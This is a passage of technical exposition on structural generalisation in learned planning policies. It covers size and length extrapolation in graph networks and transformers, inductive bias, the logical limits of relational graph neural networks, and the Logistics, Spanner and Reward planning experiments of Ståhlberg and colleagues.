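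It may even take actions that are not optimal in any of the candidate processes. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. Looking through the windows works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. A hand-drawn map identifies the enclosure exactly, and the robot can learn to read every training map without error, so training favours the map. If the robot then reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

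Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a better choice of representation or network cannot fully solve this problem. That holds as long as real uncertainty remains. If one policy is best in every process that fits the evidence, the agent does not need to know which process it is in. An inductive bias strong enough to leave only processes that share a best policy would therefore remove the problem.

The planning experiments are roughly parallel. Ståhlberg and colleagues ran their policies either by choosing steps at random or by always taking the most likely step that didn't return the agent to a state it remembered visiting. In Logistics, before the extra atoms were added, one version of the policy solved 3 of 22 instances by random choice and 17 with the memory. The memory works much like crossing off wrong guesses, but it was slow. On the 15 solved instances with known shortest plans, the solutions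 took 23,839 steps in total, against a minimum of 308.

### From small graphs to large ones

Size shift is the form of underspecification that matters most for structural generalisation. Researchers have made theoretical progress on it, mostly for supervised tasks on graphs.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ordinary ReLU networks continue almost in a straight line soon after they leave the range of their training data. A network that fits x² up to x = 2 and then keeps the slope it has there predicts 36 at x = 10 instead of 100. Such networks can therefore extend linear functions but not most others.

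This helps explain why some graph networks generalise to larger graphs. The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths repeats a single step. For each neighbour of a node, it adds the neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, and the smallest of these sums becomes the node's new distance. If the architecture already takes a minimum over neighbours, the trainable part only has to learn the sum, which is linear. Many architectures instead add up the neighbours' messages, so the trainable part has to approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training range. Xu and colleagues confirmed this difference in experiments, but proved their hypothesis only for a simplified case.

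A network that can express the right solution for every size may still learn a wrong one. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) use the word "pattern" for what a graph network can detect around a node. On a graph without labels, the pattern after one round of message passing is the node's number of neighbours. After two rounds it also includes how many neighbours each neighbour has. They prove that if every large graph contains a pattern absent from the small ones, then for any task a graph network can solve, there is a slightly deeper network that is perfect on the small graphs and wrong by any chosen amount on the large ones. For example, a network can count edges by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total. A bad network does the same for nodes with up to N neighbours, where N is the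 most any node has in the small graphs, and outputs something else for the rest.

Training can produce a network that fits graphs of the training size but fails on larger ones. Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed network and trained a second network of the same type to match it, so a perfect solution was sure to exist. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and any two nodes had a 30 per cent chance of being connected. The loss was practically zero on held-out graphs of that size, but it rose steadily on graphs of up to 150 nodes, where each node has more neighbours on average. When they lowered the chance of a connection to keep the average number of neighbours the same, the network did much better on large graphs. The change in each node's surroundings therefore hurt performance more than the increase in the number of nodes.

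In Delivery, this suggests that enlarging the grid should cause less trouble than adding packages. A cell has at most four neighbours on a grid of any size, but the target cell is linked to every package already delivered there.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, gave the first guarantee that training on a few small graphs can be enough for a network to generalise to graphs of any size. They combined an architecture that takes minimums with a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. If such a network gets close enough to the lowest possible penalised loss on a handful of chosen graphs, it must carry out Bellman–Ford, with an error proportional to the gap between its loss and that minimum. They also trained the same network to compute two steps of the algorithm, with and without a practical version of the penalty.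 The table gives the average relative error on sparse random graphs for one pass through the network and for three consecutive passes, which compute six steps.

| Training and use | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, one pass | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, three passes | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Penalty, one pass | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Penalty, three passes | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

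Without the penalty, the error on one pass hardly depends on the number of nodes. Nodes in these graphs have about five neighbours at every graph size, so the result fits the account of Yehudai and colleagues. The error grows when the network has to compute more steps. On a separate test set that included dense graphs, adding the penalty reduced the error from 0.288 to 0.006 with the same architecture, data and task.

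Wittig and colleagues extended the theory to a broad class of algorithms. For K steps of Bellman–Ford, they need only K + 1 training graphs, although the edge lengths in those graphs grow exponentially with K. Their guarantee does not cover counting a node's neighbours when the number is unbounded, even though a network can express this function. They also do not prove that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, so the theory addresses underspecification but not whether training finds such a solution.

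Results on other tasks are mixed. *GraphUniverse* (2025) reports results for networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 700. Accuracy fell by only about 2 per cent when assigning nodes to communities, a task that depends mainly on a node's surroundings. A standard graph network that had learned to count the triangles in a whole graph failed on the larger graphs, while two networks with more global components kept their performance.

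### From short sequences to long ones

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, face the same problem with longer inputs, and plans also get longer as instances grow. The best predictor of success is whether the task can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers tend to extend to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve and tend to fail on other tasks. A guarantee also exists for the tasks C-RASP can solve, but it assumes an idealised learner that trains on ever longer inputs.

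*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested this by training transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols. The transformers stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols if the pattern was expressible in C-RASP. On the other patterns, accuracy fell as the strings got longer. Until recently, the theory did not specify how long the training strings have to be or how many are needed. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives much better bounds on the number needed, but only for restricted parts of C-RASP.

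### Short plans and general policies

In the tower example, the general solution scored the same as the alternative, but it can also score worse. Geffner and Bonet (2026), in *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, give a Blocksworld strategy that moves all blocks to the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. It solves every instance with n blocks in at most 2(n − 1) moves.

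The strategy of dismantling towers before building the goal can still be wasteful. Suppose nine blocks already form the right tower and the goal is to put a tenth on top. The shortest plan has one move, but this strategy takes eight to dismantle the tower and nine to build the new one. If every action gives a reward of −1, training pushes the policy away from this strategy.

Some of that pressure is useful, since it favours leaving correctly placed blocks alone. But finding the shortest plans in Blocksworld is NP-hard. On small training instances, a large network can still fit the shortest plans case by case, and it then scores better than it would by following any simple general rule. This fit is not guaranteed to extend to larger instances.

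Logistics has the same conflict. After adding the missing atoms, Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective from minimising the expected number of steps to maximising the probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle. Coverage rose from 91 to 100 per cent. On the instances where the minimum plan length was known, the plans shortened from about 4.5 times that length to 1.1 times.

The conflict does not always prevent generalisation. In Blocksworld, the same researchers kept the step-counting objective, and their policies solved every test instance, including some with 20 blocks and several goal towers. On the 16 single-tower instances where they could compute the shortest plans, one policy took 478 steps in total, two more than the minimum. NP-hardness is a worst-case property, and the test instances may have been easier.

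### Rewards that exploration rarely reaches

In many tasks the agent earns a reward only at the goal. Until it first reaches the goal, everything it tries brings the same return, so the updates contain no information about which actions were better. At first the agent can only try actions more or less at random.

The chance of reaching a goal through random actions shrinks very quickly with distance. For example, a task might have two actions per state, one leading a step closer to the goal and the other leading back to the start. Reaching the goal then takes an average of 14 random actions from 3 steps away, 2,046 from 10 steps, and about 2.1 million from 20.

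Mistakes are easier to correct in Blocksworld, where an agent can undo a wrong move in one step, but there are many more states. Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. If the goal is one particular tower of ten, an agent that moves at random will return to it less than once in 58.9 million moves on average. PPO's failure to learn Kangaroo without enemies is another example of this problem.

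Ståhlberg and colleagues largely avoided this problem. Since they had every reachable state of each training instance, they could start each update from a random one, so states next to the goal came up regularly. Following the policy for several steps between restarts gave worse results. Their high coverage therefore does not show that an agent exploring from the initial state would have learned the same policies. The method also needs instances small enough to enumerate, with at most 200,000 transitions. Best-first search, which keeps a list of promising states and returns to them, is another way to reach distant goals.

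Poor exploration can also bring back underspecification. If an agent earns rewards only on small instances, it learns only from those, and many policies may fit them but fail on large ones.

### More varied training instances

The obvious explanation is that the training sets were too narrow, and there is good evidence for it. Placing a few coins at random changed what agents learned in CoinRun, and Procgen agents performed as well on new levels as on training levels after training on thousands of levels. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on only 50 mazes, its return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. Yehudai and colleagues found that their networks improved on graphs of 150 nodes as the largest training graphs approached that size, and that even a single labelled example from the larger graphs helped significantly.

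The kinds of examples in the training set matter more than their number. Xu and colleagues trained networks to find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph. Networks trained only on cycles, or only on graphs where every node had four neighbours, generalised poorly however many such graphs the training set contained. The guarantees for shortest paths need only a few training graphs, but someone who already knows the algorithm has to choose them. For most planning domains, nobody knows in advance which instances would rule out every wrong policy.

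More instances also do not help a network that cannot express the solution, and larger instances make distant goals harder to find. Adding instances only partly fixes even underspecification when the class has no largest instance. Adding six-block towers to the training set rules out min(x, 4), but min(x, 5) then fits all the data and fails in the same way on towers one block taller.

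## Inductive bias and the claim that the right architecture is enough

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell's classic definition from 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote, covers every reason for preferring one generalisation to another except consistency with the examples. For instance, x and min(x, 4) fit the data equally well on Blocksworld towers of up to five blocks, so a learner needs a bias to choose between them.

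No learner can generalise without an inductive bias. Suppose a program has to learn when the agent in Delivery should pick something up. Its input is three true-or-false features of each state: whether the agent is holding a package, whether an undelivered package lies in its cell, and whether the cell is a corner. These features have eight combinations, and the training data give the right answer for five of them. Those five are the four combinations away from corners and the one in which the agent is in a corner, holding nothing, with no undelivered package in the cell. That leaves three combinations open, so 2³ = 8 different rules agree with all the data. For each open combination, the agent picks up under four of these rules and does not under the other four.

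A learner that prefers rules with few features does better. Only one rule that fits the data uses fewer than three features: pick up if the hand is empty and a package lies in the cell. This rule is right, but only because corners make no difference in Delivery. If packages in corners were glued to the floor, the same data and the same preference would produce a wrong rule. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, cite the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Generalisation requires some preference among functions, and every learning algorithm does better on some kinds of data than on others.

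### Where biases come from

The architecture is only one source of bias. The table lists five.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A shortest-path network takes a minimum over neighbours, so its trainable part only has to learn to add |
| Loss | A penalty on large weights favours x over min(x, 4) |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent leaves a weight that never affects the training loss at its random starting value |
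| Training data | A few randomly placed coins in CoinRun make "run to the right" a worse policy than "get the coin" |
| Input format | An Atari agent receives positions measured from the player instead of from a corner of the screen |

Training data are a borderline case of inductive bias, because Mitchell's definition excludes consistency with the examples. But someone chooses which examples to generate, and that choice can have the same effect as a choice of architecture. For example, a designer may want a network to give the same output wherever an object appears in an image. Goyal and Bengio list several ways to do this. The network can use convolutions, which apply the same small function at every position, and pool the results. It can also average its predictions over shifted copies of the image, or train on shifted copies.

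They describe biases as "training data in disguise" and expect good ones to matter less on very large datasets. For structural generalisation, however, the extra data would have to be of the right kind, because a million more towers of up to five blocks would still not rule out min(x, 4).

Some biases exclude functions, and others only rank them. A network that computes a · x, with one adjustable weight a, cannot express min(x, 4). The ReLU network from the tower example can express both functions, and the penalty on its weight only favours x. If that preference is wrong, training on taller towers can overrule it, but no amount of data helps a network that cannot express the right function. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) describes this problem for programs that learn concepts in a fixed language. Such a program cannot learn a concept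 that its language cannot describe. The paper proposes programs that extend the language automatically.

### Invariance and equivariance

The most exact account of architectural bias uses symmetry. It starts from a *group* of transformations, a set that contains the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of applying any two in turn. For example, all reorderings of a list of packages form a group.

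A function f is *invariant* under a group if f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x, so transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output changes in the same way as the input. In Delivery, the number of steps to the goal should be invariant when packages swap names. The choice of action should be equivariant, because swapping the names p1 and p2 should turn pick(p1, c) into pick(p2, c).

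Summing over objects guarantees invariance under reordering. Suppose the agent stands on the target of an open grid, and three packages lie 2, 5 and 3 steps away. Fetching a package from d steps away takes 2d + 2 actions, including the pick-up and the drop. The total is

(2·2 + 2) + (2·5 + 2) + (2·3 + 2) = 6 + 12 + 8 = 26.

All six orders of the packages give 26. A fourth package, 4 steps away, adds 10 and requires no change to the formula.

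A fully connected layer would compute w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + b, with a separate weight for each place in the list. Its output does not depend on the order only if training happens to make the three weights equal, and it has no weight for a fourth package. The general form of the sum is ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)), where φ and ρ are trainable functions. The result is the same for any order of the inputs, whatever φ and ρ are.

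### The architectural position

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, argue that a top priority for AI research should be combinatorial generalisation, which means building new inferences and behaviours from known parts. To achieve it, they want networks that work with explicit entities and relations. On their account, common architectures already contain some assumptions about entities and relations. A convolutional network reuses one function across an image, and a recurrent network reuses one across time steps. A *graph network* reuses functions across any set of objects and any pattern of relations between them.

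One of their examples is predicting the motion of balls connected by springs. The network applies one function g to every spring, to compute something like the force on a ball. It adds up the results at each ball and applies a second function f to update the ball's position and velocity. In a simple form, the new state of ball i is

xᵢ′ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the balls attached to ball i. This update is equivariant under reordering, and it works for any number of balls. Reuse also gets more out of the data. A scene with four balls, all connected to one another, contains 12 examples of one ball acting on another.

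Battaglia and colleagues cite several successes. Networks that had learned to predict one step of a physical simulation could simulate thousands of steps, and they worked on systems with twice or half as many objects. In other studies, policies worked with numbers of objects they had not been trained on.

An image does not come with a list of objects, so a common substitute is to treat each patch of a convolutional network's output as an object. The network then relates every patch to every other through *attention*, which computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. In Zambaldi and colleagues' 2018 work on relational deep reinforcement learning, an agent with this design solved puzzles with keys and locked boxes that were more complex than those it had trained on. But patches need not correspond to real objects, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number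 of patches.

Goyal and Bengio believe that deep learning has succeeded partly because of its existing biases and needs more of them, modelled on conscious human thought and going beyond objects and relations. For instance, they propose that people can usually name the important variables in words, that each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables, and that a change in the world usually affects only one or a few of them. If a network kept such pieces of knowledge separate, it could recombine them in new situations.

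*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this programme into an architecture, usually called RIMs. It divides a recurrent network into several small modules, each with its own weights and memory. At every time step, the modules compete for the input through attention. A fixed number of modules win, read the input and update their memory, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The winning modules can then read from the memories of all the modules.

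In one test, the network had to read a short sequence, wait through a run of blank inputs and then reproduce the sequence. When trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200, RIMs had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and at least 3.56 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. RIMs trained on videos of four bouncing balls also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. In a BabyAI task, an agent with RIMs always fetched the right object among familiar distractors. Among new distractors it sometimes failed, but it still did much better than an LSTM agent.

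Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to recognise small handwritten digits pixel by pixel, then tested them on larger images, where the advantage of RIMs depended on how many modules were active. On the largest images, RIMs with four of six modules active reached 38.1 per cent accuracy, but those with five active reached only 22.1 per cent, slightly below a transformer's 22.9. The Atari experiments compared how well agents learned each game, so they are not evidence of generalisation to changed games.

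### Three premises

The claim that the right architecture is enough combines three premises:

1. General solutions share a structure.
2. A designer can build this structure into an architecture.
3. Training will then find a general solution.

In planning, general solutions share some structure. Action schemas do not mention particular objects, so a policy should not depend on what the objects are called. Other regularities hold only in some domains. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, which relied on hand-made features of Go and on symmetries of its board. Its successor AlphaZero used neither, played Go better and also learned chess and shogi. Chess lacks the rotational symmetry of Go because its pawns move only forward.

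Designers can build in some of this structure exactly. A sum over objects doesn't depend on their order, and relative coordinates don't depend on where the whole scene lies. That is why the agent with relative coordinates lost almost no performance when Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture.

The ideas about conscious thought are harder to build in. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that it is sometimes unclear how to turn a bias into a learning method, and that combining their proposals in one system is an open question. Battaglia and colleagues note that graphs do not easily represent recursion or "repeat until" loops. Even the Delivery policy repeats its steps until no package remains, although the agent can do this by applying the same network at each step.

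The third premise is the weakest. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether training finds a structure that the architecture makes available. They generated data from known rules, so they knew what the modules should learn. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects a rule. The answer is y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, with different coefficients for each rule. The modular networks had as many modules as rules and received fresh examples at every training step, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

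Ideally, each module would learn one rule, and it helped when the researchers assigned the rules to modules by hand. A modular network that had to learn the assignment beat a single large network by only a small margin. Sometimes training collapsed, leaving one module permanently inactive while another covered two rules. The benefit of specialisation was large only when the task had many rules.

*A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) raises a similar doubt about attention, which may not produce modules with stable, separate roles because the few inputs it selects can change from one step to the next. Attention may still help, because a module with fewer inputs is less likely to receive input unlike its training data.

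The shortest-path experiments of Nerem and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their architecture could represent the general solution, but training came close to it only with an added penalty on the weights.

### Biases from the training signal and the settings

A designer can also change the bias by giving the network something extra to predict. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, did this with 4 × 4 boards of red and white tiles. To find patterns that seem natural to people, they repeatedly asked participants to guess the colour of a hidden tile, on the assumption that a very simple rule had produced the board. They then trained a small network to make such guesses and used it to generate control boards with similar statistics. The task was to uncover all the red tiles on a hidden board and as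 few white ones as possible.

People did better on the human boards than on the control boards, but an agent trained only on human boards did better on the control boards. Kumar and colleagues then trained agents that also had to predict a numerical encoding of a description of the board.

| Extra prediction target | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Descriptions written by people | Better on human boards, as people are |
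| Computer-written lists of the red tiles' positions | Still better on control boards |
| Drawing programs with reusable subroutines | Better on human boards |
| Drawing programs with elementary moves only | No significant difference |

People's descriptions used concepts such as lines, shapes and letters, and the subroutines captured some of the same patterns. All the agents had the same basic network and the same training boards, so the difference came from the prediction target. But the agent trained with human descriptions did worse than the original agent on the control boards. Because every board had 16 tiles, the experiment does not test generalisation to new sizes.

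Many reinforcement learning agents also contain biases in their settings. Hessel and colleagues examined four that were common in Atari agents:

- clipping every reward to between −1 and 1
- using a discount factor tuned by hand
- repeating every action four times
- shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and combining four frames

They replaced these with components that adapt during training. For example, the agent learned how long to repeat each action. On 57 Atari games, the adaptive components did about as well as the hand-built ones or slightly better, except that reward clipping clearly outperformed its adaptive replacement. Clipping makes an agent pursue frequent rewards instead of large ones, which happens to work well in many Atari games.

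The researchers then tested both kinds of agent on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them. The adaptive agent did much better on average. Settings tuned for one benchmark can therefore hurt performance on another, and they can distort a comparison between architectures if they suit one network better than the other.

### The charge of vagueness

Geffner criticises researchers for often using "inductive bias" to mean intuitions that they neither state formally nor evaluate explicitly. Researchers build an idea such as objects or sparse interactions into a network, then compare its scores with a baseline's. He thinks this leaves open what the network is supposed to learn and how to define that mathematically, independently of any method for computing it.

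One of his examples is RIMs. Their equations are exact, but the claim that the modules learn separate mechanisms of the environment is vague. In the blank stretch of the copying task, a distinct set of modules becomes active, which is some evidence of specialisation. But most of the evidence is that RIMs make fewer errors than other networks, and this could have other causes. Goyal and colleagues also present RIMs as a way to test a broader hypothesis and expect that better architectures exist, so if RIMs failed on a task, it would be hard to tell whether the hypothesis or the design was at fault. Battaglia and colleagues likewise say their description of relational bias is "not a precise, formal definition".

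One reply is that part of the field is fully formal. *Geometric deep learning* derives architectures from the symmetries of a problem, and Geffner himself credits Bronstein and colleagues (2021) with grounding inductive bias in invariance. For example, one can prove that a network that sums over objects gives the same output whatever their order.

This answers the objection of vagueness for symmetries, but it does not fully specify what the network should learn. Both x and min(x, 4) are invariant under renaming the blocks. Renaming the blocks in a five-block problem only produces another five-block problem, so invariance alone does not determine what a network should do with six. Applying the same functions to every block lets the network accept a sixth, but it can still compute either x or min(x, 4).

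Defenders of the architectural approach can also point to its record. Convolutions work very well on images, and graph networks have repeatedly handled more objects than they were trained on. These results are a good reason to use such designs, and Geffner does not deny that deep learning is powerful. But he objects that even when a network could in principle learn a policy that works for every problem size, it is not clear why it should.

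Past successes are also of limited help when a network fails in a new domain. In Logistics, Ståhlberg and colleagues could identify the property their network was unable to compute and supply it as extra atoms, so they did not have to try one architecture after another.

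## What a graph neural network can represent

Ståhlberg and colleagues could diagnose the Logistics failure because logicians had already worked out the limits of networks like theirs. Their *relational graph network* passes messages between objects that appear together in an atom that is true in a state. Few architectures fit planning problems as closely, so it is a good test of how much architecture can help generalisation.

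### From atoms to a value

The input consists of the atoms true in the state and the goal atoms, which are written with a second copy of each predicate. The computation can be outlined in five steps, following the pseudocode in Geffner and Bonet.

1. Every object o starts with the same vector of numbers f(o), for example all zeros.
2. Each predicate p has its own small network Mₚ. For every atom p(o₁, …, oₘ) in the input, Mₚ takes the vectors of the atom's objects, in order, and outputs one message for each of them.
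3. Each object combines the messages it receives with a function that ignores their order, such as a sum or a maximum.
4. A small network U, the same for all objects, computes the object's new vector from its old vector and the combined message.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or layers. A *readout* then passes each vector through a small network, adds up the results and turns the sum into a single number, V(s).

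Training adjusts only the small networks. Their number depends on the domain's predicates, not on the number of objects, so weights trained on five blocks can also be applied to 500.

Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, C is on the table, and the goal is to clear C. The atoms are on(A, B), on(B, C), clear(A), ontable(C) and the goal atom clear_G(C). The network can estimate the remaining moves by counting the blocks above each block. All counts start at 0. With one choice of weights, each atom on(x, y) sends y the value of x's count plus 1, and all other count messages are 0. Each block then takes the largest message it receives as its new count.

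| Atom | Message to first block | Message to second block |
|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) | A: 0 | B: 0 + 1 = 1 |
| on(B, C) | B: 0 | C: 0 + 1 = 1 |
| clear(A) | A: 0 | |
| ontable(C) | C: 0 | |

The new counts are 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. C's count is still too low because B's count did not yet include A when on(B, C) sent its message. In the second round, on(B, C) sends 1 + 1 = 2, and C's count becomes 2. clear_G(C) has also marked C, using a second number in C's vector. A readout that adds up the counts of marked blocks gives V = 2, the number of moves needed.

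### Colouring and two-variable logic

*Weisfeiler–Leman colouring* is a procedure for detecting that two graphs differ. All nodes start with the same colour unless they have labels. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and the number of its neighbours of each colour. The procedure stops when a round gives no two nodes of the same colour different new colours. If the two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different.

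Some different graphs end up with the same colours. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the example of a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours of its own colour, so no round separates any nodes. In a graph network, all six nodes likewise start with the same vector and receive the same messages, so they end with the same vector, and the readout gives the same output for both graphs whatever the weights. Yet if the edges were roads, a truck could reach all six places in one graph and only three in the other. If one node in each graph is marked, for instance as the truck's position, the colouring separates the graphs after two rounds.

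Grohe explains that this correspondence is exact for ordinary graph networks, meaning that some network can distinguish two nodes if and only if the colouring gives them different colours. The colouring also corresponds exactly to *two-variable counting logic*, or C2, which is first-order logic with only two variables, x and y, plus quantifiers such as "at least five". Two graphs receive the same colours if and only if no C2 formula is true of one and false of the other.

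A formula with two variables can describe more than two objects, because it can reuse the variables. The formula ∃y (on(y, x) ∧ ∃x on(x, y)) is true of a block x if some block y is on it and another block is on y. The second ∃x reuses x for the third block, since the rest of the formula doesn't refer to the original one.

Logistics requires checking whether a package inside a truck is already in its destination city, and this trick fails for that property. One chain of atoms leads from the package to the truck, the truck's location and that location's city. Another leads from the package to its goal location and that location's city. The property holds only if both chains end at the same city, and two variables are not enough to keep track of the package and the city while also following a chain.

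For example, consider two states in which two packages are in trucks in different cities, and the only plane is in a third. In the first state, each truck is in its own package's destination city but not yet at the right address. In the second, each truck is in the other package's destination city. The atoms of the first state form two separate rings, each made up of a package, a truck, a location, a city and a goal location. The atoms of the second form one ring twice as long. As with the triangles and the ring of six, a network whose objects all start with the same vector must give both states the same value. But the first state is four actions from the goal (a drive and an unloading for each package), while the second is further away because both packages still have to be flown to their destination cities.

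### Falling short of the logic

C2 is an upper limit on what these networks can distinguish, and the relational version does not quite reach it. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives an example of two states that the relational version cannot distinguish. There are two objects, a and b, and one predicate, q, and the goal is q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one state, both of these atoms are true, so the goal is reached. In the other, q(a, a) and q(b, b) are true instead, and the goal is two actions away. A C2 formula can separate the states by expressing that some goal atom is false.

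The network cannot separate the two states. Since a and b start with the same vector, q(a, a) produces the same pair of messages as q(a, b). In both states each object receives one message for the first position of q and one for the second, so the vectors never differ. Chen tried 100,000 sets of random weights, and the outputs for the two states always stayed within 1 per cent of each other. Chen also trained the network on only these two states, with target values of 2 and 0. The average error never fell below 1, the same error as a constant guess.

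The example is artificial, but the weakness it exposes in matching goal atoms against true atoms could matter in any domain. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* uses a version of the network that receives each goal atom in one of two forms, depending on whether the atom is already true, and this is enough to separate Chen's two states.

### The value-function experiments

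In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) aimed to learn policies that solve nearly all larger instances, or else to explain the failure and, where possible, repair it by logical means.

They trained the network to satisfy V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′), where s′ ranges over the possible next states. If this holds everywhere except at the goal, some next state always has a value at least 1 lower, so a policy that moves to the lowest value keeps making progress. Extra penalties kept V(s) between the true distance to the goal and twice that distance. These penalties use exact distances computed in advance, so the training was more supervised than the title suggests. When they required equality instead, coverage in Blocksworld fell from 100 per cent to zero because of the conflict between shortest plans and general policies.

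The network had 30 layers and represented each object with 64 numbers. The table gives the number of objects in training and testing, and the test instances solved by always moving to the next state with the lowest value, with and without a memory that rules out states already visited.

| Domain and task | Objects in training | Objects in testing | Solved with memory | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
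| Blocksworld: build a tower | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| Delivery: bring packages to a cell | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 of 15 | 15 |
| Gripper: carry balls to another room | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 of 16 | 16 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 |
| Visitall: visit cells of a grid | 4–16 | 25–121 | 14 of 14 | 11 |
| Logistics: deliver packages between cities | 5–18 | 15–37 | 17 of 28 | 0 |
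| Reward: collect rewards in a grid with obstacles | 9–100 | 225–625 | 11 of 15 | 3 |
| Spanner, with walking back allowed | 6–33 | 22–320 | 30 of 41 | 24 |

With the memory, the policies solved every test instance in five of the eight domains. They solved about 60 per cent of the instances in Logistics and 73 per cent in both Reward and Spanner. Outside Logistics, the solutions were also short. In Miconic, the policy took 1,170 steps in total on the 35 instances with known shortest plans, six more than the minimum.

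### Two kinds of missing information

For Logistics, the researchers added atoms for four *compositions*, relations made by chaining other relations together:

- the city where a package is
- the city where a package should go
- the location of a package that is inside a truck
- the city of a package that is inside a truck

With these atoms, the policy solved all 28 instances. The architecture and the loss stayed the same, which strongly supports the diagnosis.

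However, the atoms were only a partial fix and did not by themselves produce a policy that goes directly to the goal. Without the memory, the policy still solved only 4 of the 28 instances, and even with the memory its plans were about 5.6 times as long as the shortest ones.

Information crosses only one atom per round, which limits the network to distances of 30 steps. It failed on Reward and Spanner because of this limit. The largest Reward test grids were 25 by 25 cells, with opposite corners 48 steps apart, not counting detours around obstacles. The same limit can affect Blocksworld, since counting the blocks above a block takes one round per block. This limit is separate from the one on variables. For any fixed distance, a C2 formula can state that a red node lies within that distance, but the formula gets longer as the distance grows.

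In Spanner, extra atoms removed the distance limit. The locations form a corridor, and the original atoms link only neighbouring locations. The researchers added the *transitive closure* of this relation, an atom for every pair of locations where one lies to the right of the other. The distance to the exit equals the number of locations to the agent's right, which a network can now count in a single round.

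With these atoms and only 2 layers, the network solved all 36 test instances. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 73 per cent, because the researchers had replaced the longest corridors with shorter ones to limit the number of extra atoms. On the new test set, a 10-layer network without the atoms solved 12 instances, and a 5-layer network with them solved 31. The researchers suggest that cutting 5 layers to 2 probably helped by reducing overfitting, so extra depth can hurt when the input already contains the needed relation.

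Adding the transitive closure would not help in Reward. Every free cell in a connected grid can be reached from every other, so the closure would contain no information about distance. The researchers did not fix the problem in this domain.

### The actor-critic experiments

In actor-critic experiments first presented at a conference in 2023 (the online version dates from December 2025), Ståhlberg and colleagues used the same kind of network to represent a policy as well as a value function. The network processes the current state and each possible next state. For every object, a small network takes that object's vectors from both states and can detect changes, such as the agent dropping something. Adding up the results over all objects gives each next state a score, and the scores determine the probability of each step.

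They tested two training algorithms on ten domains. One algorithm samples a single next state for each update, and the other uses all of them. Policies trained with the second algorithm solved every test instance in six domains when they always took the most likely step to an unvisited state: single-tower Blocksworld, multiple-tower Blocksworld, Delivery, Gripper, Miconic and Visitall. In Gripper, for example, the training instances had at most 9 balls and the test instances had up to 50. The policies did not solve every instance in the other four domains: Logistics, Spanner, Grid (11 of 14 solved) and Reward (12 of 15).

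Most of the failures had familiar causes. Logistics needs relations that C2 cannot express, as does Grid, where the agent fetches keys to open locked doors. In Reward, the distances were again too long. Each experiment still needs its own diagnosis, because the Spanner failures here came from how training handled dead ends. Distance was not the cause, since the corridors had at most 20 locations, within reach of 30 layers.

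The researchers said they would show how to reach perfect coverage in all four domains, but they did so only for Logistics and Spanner. They expected the Logistics remedies to work in Grid too but had not managed to test this, because their generator produced too many trivial or unsolvable instances. They offered no remedy for Reward.

### Messages between pairs of objects

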